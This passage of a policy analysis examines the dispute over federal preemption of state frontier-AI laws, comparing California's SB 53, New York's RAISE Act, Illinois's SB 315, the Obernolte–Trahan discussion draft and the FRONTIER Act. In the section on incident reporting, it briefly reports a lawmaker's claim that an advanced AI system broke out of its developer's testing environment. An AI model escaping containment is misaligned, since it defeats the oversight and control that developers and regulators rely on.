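Obernolte and Trahan also disagreed about incentives. Obernolte expected the moratorium on state AI laws to make everyone negotiate. It would have put pressure on people who wanted AI regulation, because they could have gotten new AI-specific rules only from Congress. But companies and legislators who wanted little regulation would already have had most of what they wanted, so they would have had less reason to compromise. Later events give Trahan's view some support. The moratorium failed and California enacted SB 53, yet Obernolte and Trahan still agreed on a draft that paired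 preemption with a federal framework, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes. At least some people negotiated without a moratorium, and they may have done so partly because the spread of state laws gave industry a reason to accept federal rules.

Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat who spoke after Obernolte, accepted that the committee's job was to write laws for the whole nation. But he thought a moratorium was "untenable" because bills on privacy, social media and AI took so long to pass. Obernolte's preference for "months, not years" does little to answer this objection, because Soto doubted that Congress could move that fast.

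### Conditions for accepting preemption

By early 2026 Obernolte had moved closer to his critics on whether preemption should come before federal rules. He told Politico in *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* (2026) that without a federal framework in law, "essentially you're saying that there's no regulation", and that he did not blame people for being uncomfortable with that. His position concedes Castor's point more than it rebuts it. It answers the objection for any future bill that contains both federal rules and preemption, but it does not defend the 2025 text, which contained only the ban.

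Ted Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte, took a similar position two months earlier. He did not oppose preemption but wanted a "reasonable standard" first. State law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Obernolte had said almost the same thing in February 2025. Lieu also agreed with him that a patchwork was inefficient, but thought states were justified in acting until a national framework existed.

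Lieu's main quarrel was with the Republican leadership. He told Politico that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was "very opposed to any kind of legislation at the federal level". Scalise's spokesperson replied that preemption did not mean having "no guardrails". Four technology industry representatives told Politico that party leaders had left Obernolte out of an attempt in late 2025 to put preemption into the annual defence bill. They also doubted that the leaders wanted his compromise. Obernolte's office said he remained fully engaged with the leadership. The backers therefore had more reason to fear that Congress might pass preemption without regulation than to say that Obernolte was proposing it by 2026.

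Anthropic, which develops frontier models, also preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). It argued that without a legal duty, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. It also praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates it had disliked in SB 1047. The endorsement is evidence that one regulated company thought it could accept a state law. But Anthropic said the bill would formalise its existing practices, so compliance would probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor without them.

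Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, reached a similar position more reluctantly. He told The Hill that a year earlier he would have left AI regulation to the federal government, but that it was not taking the lead. He was sorry to see rules come from the states and expected the process to be "more painful". Obernolte would agree with that expectation, but his offer to such companies depends on Congress passing a law, which it had not done when Calkins spoke.

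Even a federal law might not satisfy Wiener, who said on the 2025 podcast that he feared a "watered-down" law combined with preemption. The "lanes" that Obernolte promises the states would let them keep much of their regulation of how AI is used, but would not reassure someone who thinks California should also be able to regulate how companies build frontier models.

Wiener will soon be able to press the point in Congress, because San Francisco voters elected him in November 2026 to the House seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push for federal* (2026) reports that he wants a strong federal AI regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a shutdown requirement. His campaign benefited from more than $3 million from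 Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Wiener rejected criticism of the money, saying the group supported him because of his record on AI laws.

In early December, Rep-elect Wiener was urging "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He still opposes broad preemption and describes the states as laboratories, so he might vote against even a strict federal law if it stopped California from going further.

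## Testing the dispute against the laws and Obernolte's own bills

### How far the state frontier laws differ

Obernolte's figure of more than a thousand state AI bills covered legislation of every kind, but few states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In June 2026 lawyers were comparing three measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that Governor JB Pritzker had yet to sign the Illinois bill. By late July the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act was listing the Illinois measure among state "statutes". Virginia has a related law, but it only requires officials to study independent auditing.

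The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the California, New York and Illinois laws have much in common. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, define catastrophic risk in similar terms, and require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. They differ mainly in the details. California allows 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires an outside audit. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership and business information with a state agency. Both states allow penalties of up to $3 million for later violations, compared with $1 million in California.

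None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. The company still has to check several definitions of an incident and deal with several agencies. The rules may also diverge, because New York officials can write regulations and California reviews its definitions every year. Obernolte's worry about changing rules therefore has some basis, but in 2026 the patchwork of frontier laws was small.

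The cost of state AI laws depends more on who must comply than on the number of bills. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic, one of those companies, said SB 53 would formalise what it already did. Obernolte's two people in a garage are unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations. They are more likely to build a product on someone else's model and face state laws on its use, such as Colorado's.

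Obernolte's own bills would leave most of those laws in place. The law firm McGuireWoods warned companies in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) not to assume that the discussion draft would end "state-law complexity" in areas such as employment, privacy and consumer protection. The garage startup example therefore supports a broader federal law better than it supports either bill he has written with Trahan.

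### What the Constitution leaves to the states

Obernolte has a strong argument that Congress can regulate frontier developers. Whether states may do so before Congress acts is a separate question, and the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on it, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), favoured California.

California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, or from those pigs' offspring, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The dormant commerce clause mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses over those from other states.

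The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade outweighed its benefits to Californians. They lost on this too, but only by five votes to four, and the five justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons. Most of the Court thought judges could still weigh burdens against benefits in a suitable case.

SB 53 looks fairly safe under this decision. It would be hard to call it protectionist, because it treats California and out-of-state companies alike and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. A challenger would probably have to show that publishing safety plans and reporting incidents burdens trade far more than it protects Californians. The rules on internal use may be more vulnerable, because they cover a model that a company uses only inside its own offices, which could be in Texas. The pork law applied to sales in California, and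 the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state.

The federal lawsuit over Colorado's act did not settle any of this, because the parties agreed to suspend enforcement and the legislature then replaced the act. President Trump's December 2025 executive order had singled out the act. But Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) notes that the order directed officials to work with Congress on a law preempting state rules. Such a law would be largely unnecessary if the Constitution already barred those rules.

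Obernolte's commerce argument therefore supports a federal law, but it does not show that California had to wait for one. His 2026 bills are also less vulnerable than the moratorium to the objection based on *Murphy v. NCAA*, because they regulate AI companies directly instead of only forbidding states to legislate.

### The discussion draft applied to three state laws

The discussion draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. DLA Piper quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". The draft would leave in place general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on activities upon or after deployment. The ban and the federal duties on transparency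 and audits would last three years.

If SB 1047 had become law, the draft would have displaced most of it, because securing a model before training, writing a safety protocol and testing for critical harm all happen before deployment. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is harder to classify. California could have argued that release is deployment, which states may regulate. A developer could have replied that obeying the ban required changing how it trained and tested the model. The requirement that operators of computing clusters identify large customers might also have survived, because it applied to companies selling computing power rather than to developers.

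The draft would probably displace SB 53's central requirement, a published framework, because much of the framework concerns how a company assesses and protects unreleased models. It is less clear whether the draft would displace the transparency report requirement, since a developer can publish the report at the moment of release. California's best case would be for keeping its rules on incidents that happen after customers start using a model. The sponsors seem to have intended the ban to cover the whole subject. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, although Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing them from preempting them.

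Colorado's 2024 act would have kept most of its duties. It treated a bank that used software to judge loan applications as a user, and the documentation the software company gave the bank concerned the sale of a finished product. The company's duty to take reasonable care against discrimination is a closer case if that duty required changes to training data. Colorado could argue that its act regulated decision-making systems rather than model development. The 2026 replacement is safer because it relies on notices, explanations, human review and documentation.

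These examples help explain why commentators disagree about the draft. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* describes the preemption as "extremely narrow", while Charlie Bullock, whose analysis the post criticises, called it "sweeping". The preemption is narrow for laws like Colorado's but broad for laws like SB 53. Trahan's office also expected the draft to displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI content, neither of which deals with catastrophic risk.

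*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the core safety work happens while a company is developing a model, so a state limited to regulating deployment could not require it. This is a good objection where only the developer can fix the fault. Colorado could make a bank reconsider a loan, but the bank could not retrain a biased model it had bought. The objection has less force where a state can forbid the harmful use.

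### Federal duties compared with SB 53

The sponsors respond to such criticism by saying that the draft would extend protections to the whole country. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would "elevate" the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks later, kept much of this plan but changed several important terms.

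| | SB 53 | Discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | No audit | Licensed auditor every six months | Annual audit, plus a licensed assessor for the largest developers |
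| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| When preemption ends | Not applicable | After three years | No end date |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than SB 53 in most respects. SB 53 lets each company set the standard for its own framework, while the FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements by regulation. It would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks.

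Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a federally licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk, and the result would depend heavily on how the assessor estimated the benefits and the risk. People harmed in a disaster could sue the assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

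The Act would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents. It counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. Introducing the bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 generally wouldn't require developers to report a harmless escape unless it involved the kind of deception that the law covers.

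The Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers that have no counterpart in SB 53. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding of danger. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison. The Act would also prevent other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the same ground by any other means.

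Sources disagree about whether the proposed federal daily fines are tougher than state penalties. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they would greatly increase a company's potential liability. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks they might be less stringent, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The federal fines look higher in the simplest case. If a developer failed to publish its framework for 30 days and a court treated this as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million under SB 53 and $30 million under the Act. Smaller frontier developers could also face the federal fines, while SB 53's penalties apply only to large ones.

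The change in thresholds would bring some developers under the main duties and release others. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have the main federal duties but not the main Californian ones. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have only the Californian ones. A developer that spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would have neither, though it would still have to publish a transparency report when it released a frontier model.

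### What states could still do under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act drops the distinction between development and use as the main test for preemption. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchasing, and enforce general laws. The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes this as matching preemption to the functions the Act itself performs, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act, and SB 315 as its targets.

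The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would apply to SB 53, which is already in force. A state could argue that the clause covers only obligations adopted after the federal law. But the clause also bars states from *enforcing* such obligations, which, together with the sponsors' summary, suggests that "new" means additional to the federal obligations. Under that reading, SB 53 would lose its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Its whistleblower protections would probably remain because they fall outside the three areas.

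On its text alone, the Act applies more directly to SB 53, the moderate law that Newsom signed, than to the strictest parts of SB 1047, which he vetoed. It would displace SB 1047's audits, published protocols and incident reports. But a state rule requiring a shutdown capability, or banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. A developer could still argue that such a rule conflicted with the federal system, and a court might agree.

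The preemption clause also covers more companies than the federal duties. The duties apply only to developers of models trained using more than 10^26 operations, while the clause protects any company that builds an AI model. If a smaller model proved able to help make a biological weapon, California could not require its developer to disclose how it had assessed the risk, even though the Act would require nothing of that developer. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Newsom had similarly objected that SB 1047's thresholds could miss dangerous smaller models.

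The preemption clause also has no separate start date, so it would normally apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, and California could not enforce its own requirement in the meantime. The largest developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the government had licensed one that could take clients. Congress could close both gaps by delaying preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty began.

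States could still help enforce the federal law. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue, but would have to give way if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. California could therefore punish a company for ignoring federal rules, but could not write stricter rules of its own in the three areas.

### Reactions and the bill's progress

On May 21, 2026, two weeks before the draft appeared, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trahan to refuse any deal that preempted state AI laws, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). Trahan had supported the coalition's campaign until then. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, helped persuade her.

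When the draft came out, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing their power to respond to harms.

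Industry was more favourable. Technology companies praised the draft, according to the Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. NetChoice, an industry association, supported the general effort but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" and worried about trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act later reserved the six-monthly assessments for the largest developers.

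Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, said the sponsors had used comments from researchers and civil society groups to improve the bill. Another Democratic cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in the current Congress. By Steinhauser's standard, the FRONTIER Act is a better exchange than the draft for the models it regulates because it adds emergency powers and faster reporting, but it still fails for smaller models and during the first year.

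The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, 2026. Obernolte sits on both. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Voters elected both Obernolte and Wiener to that Congress in November 2026.
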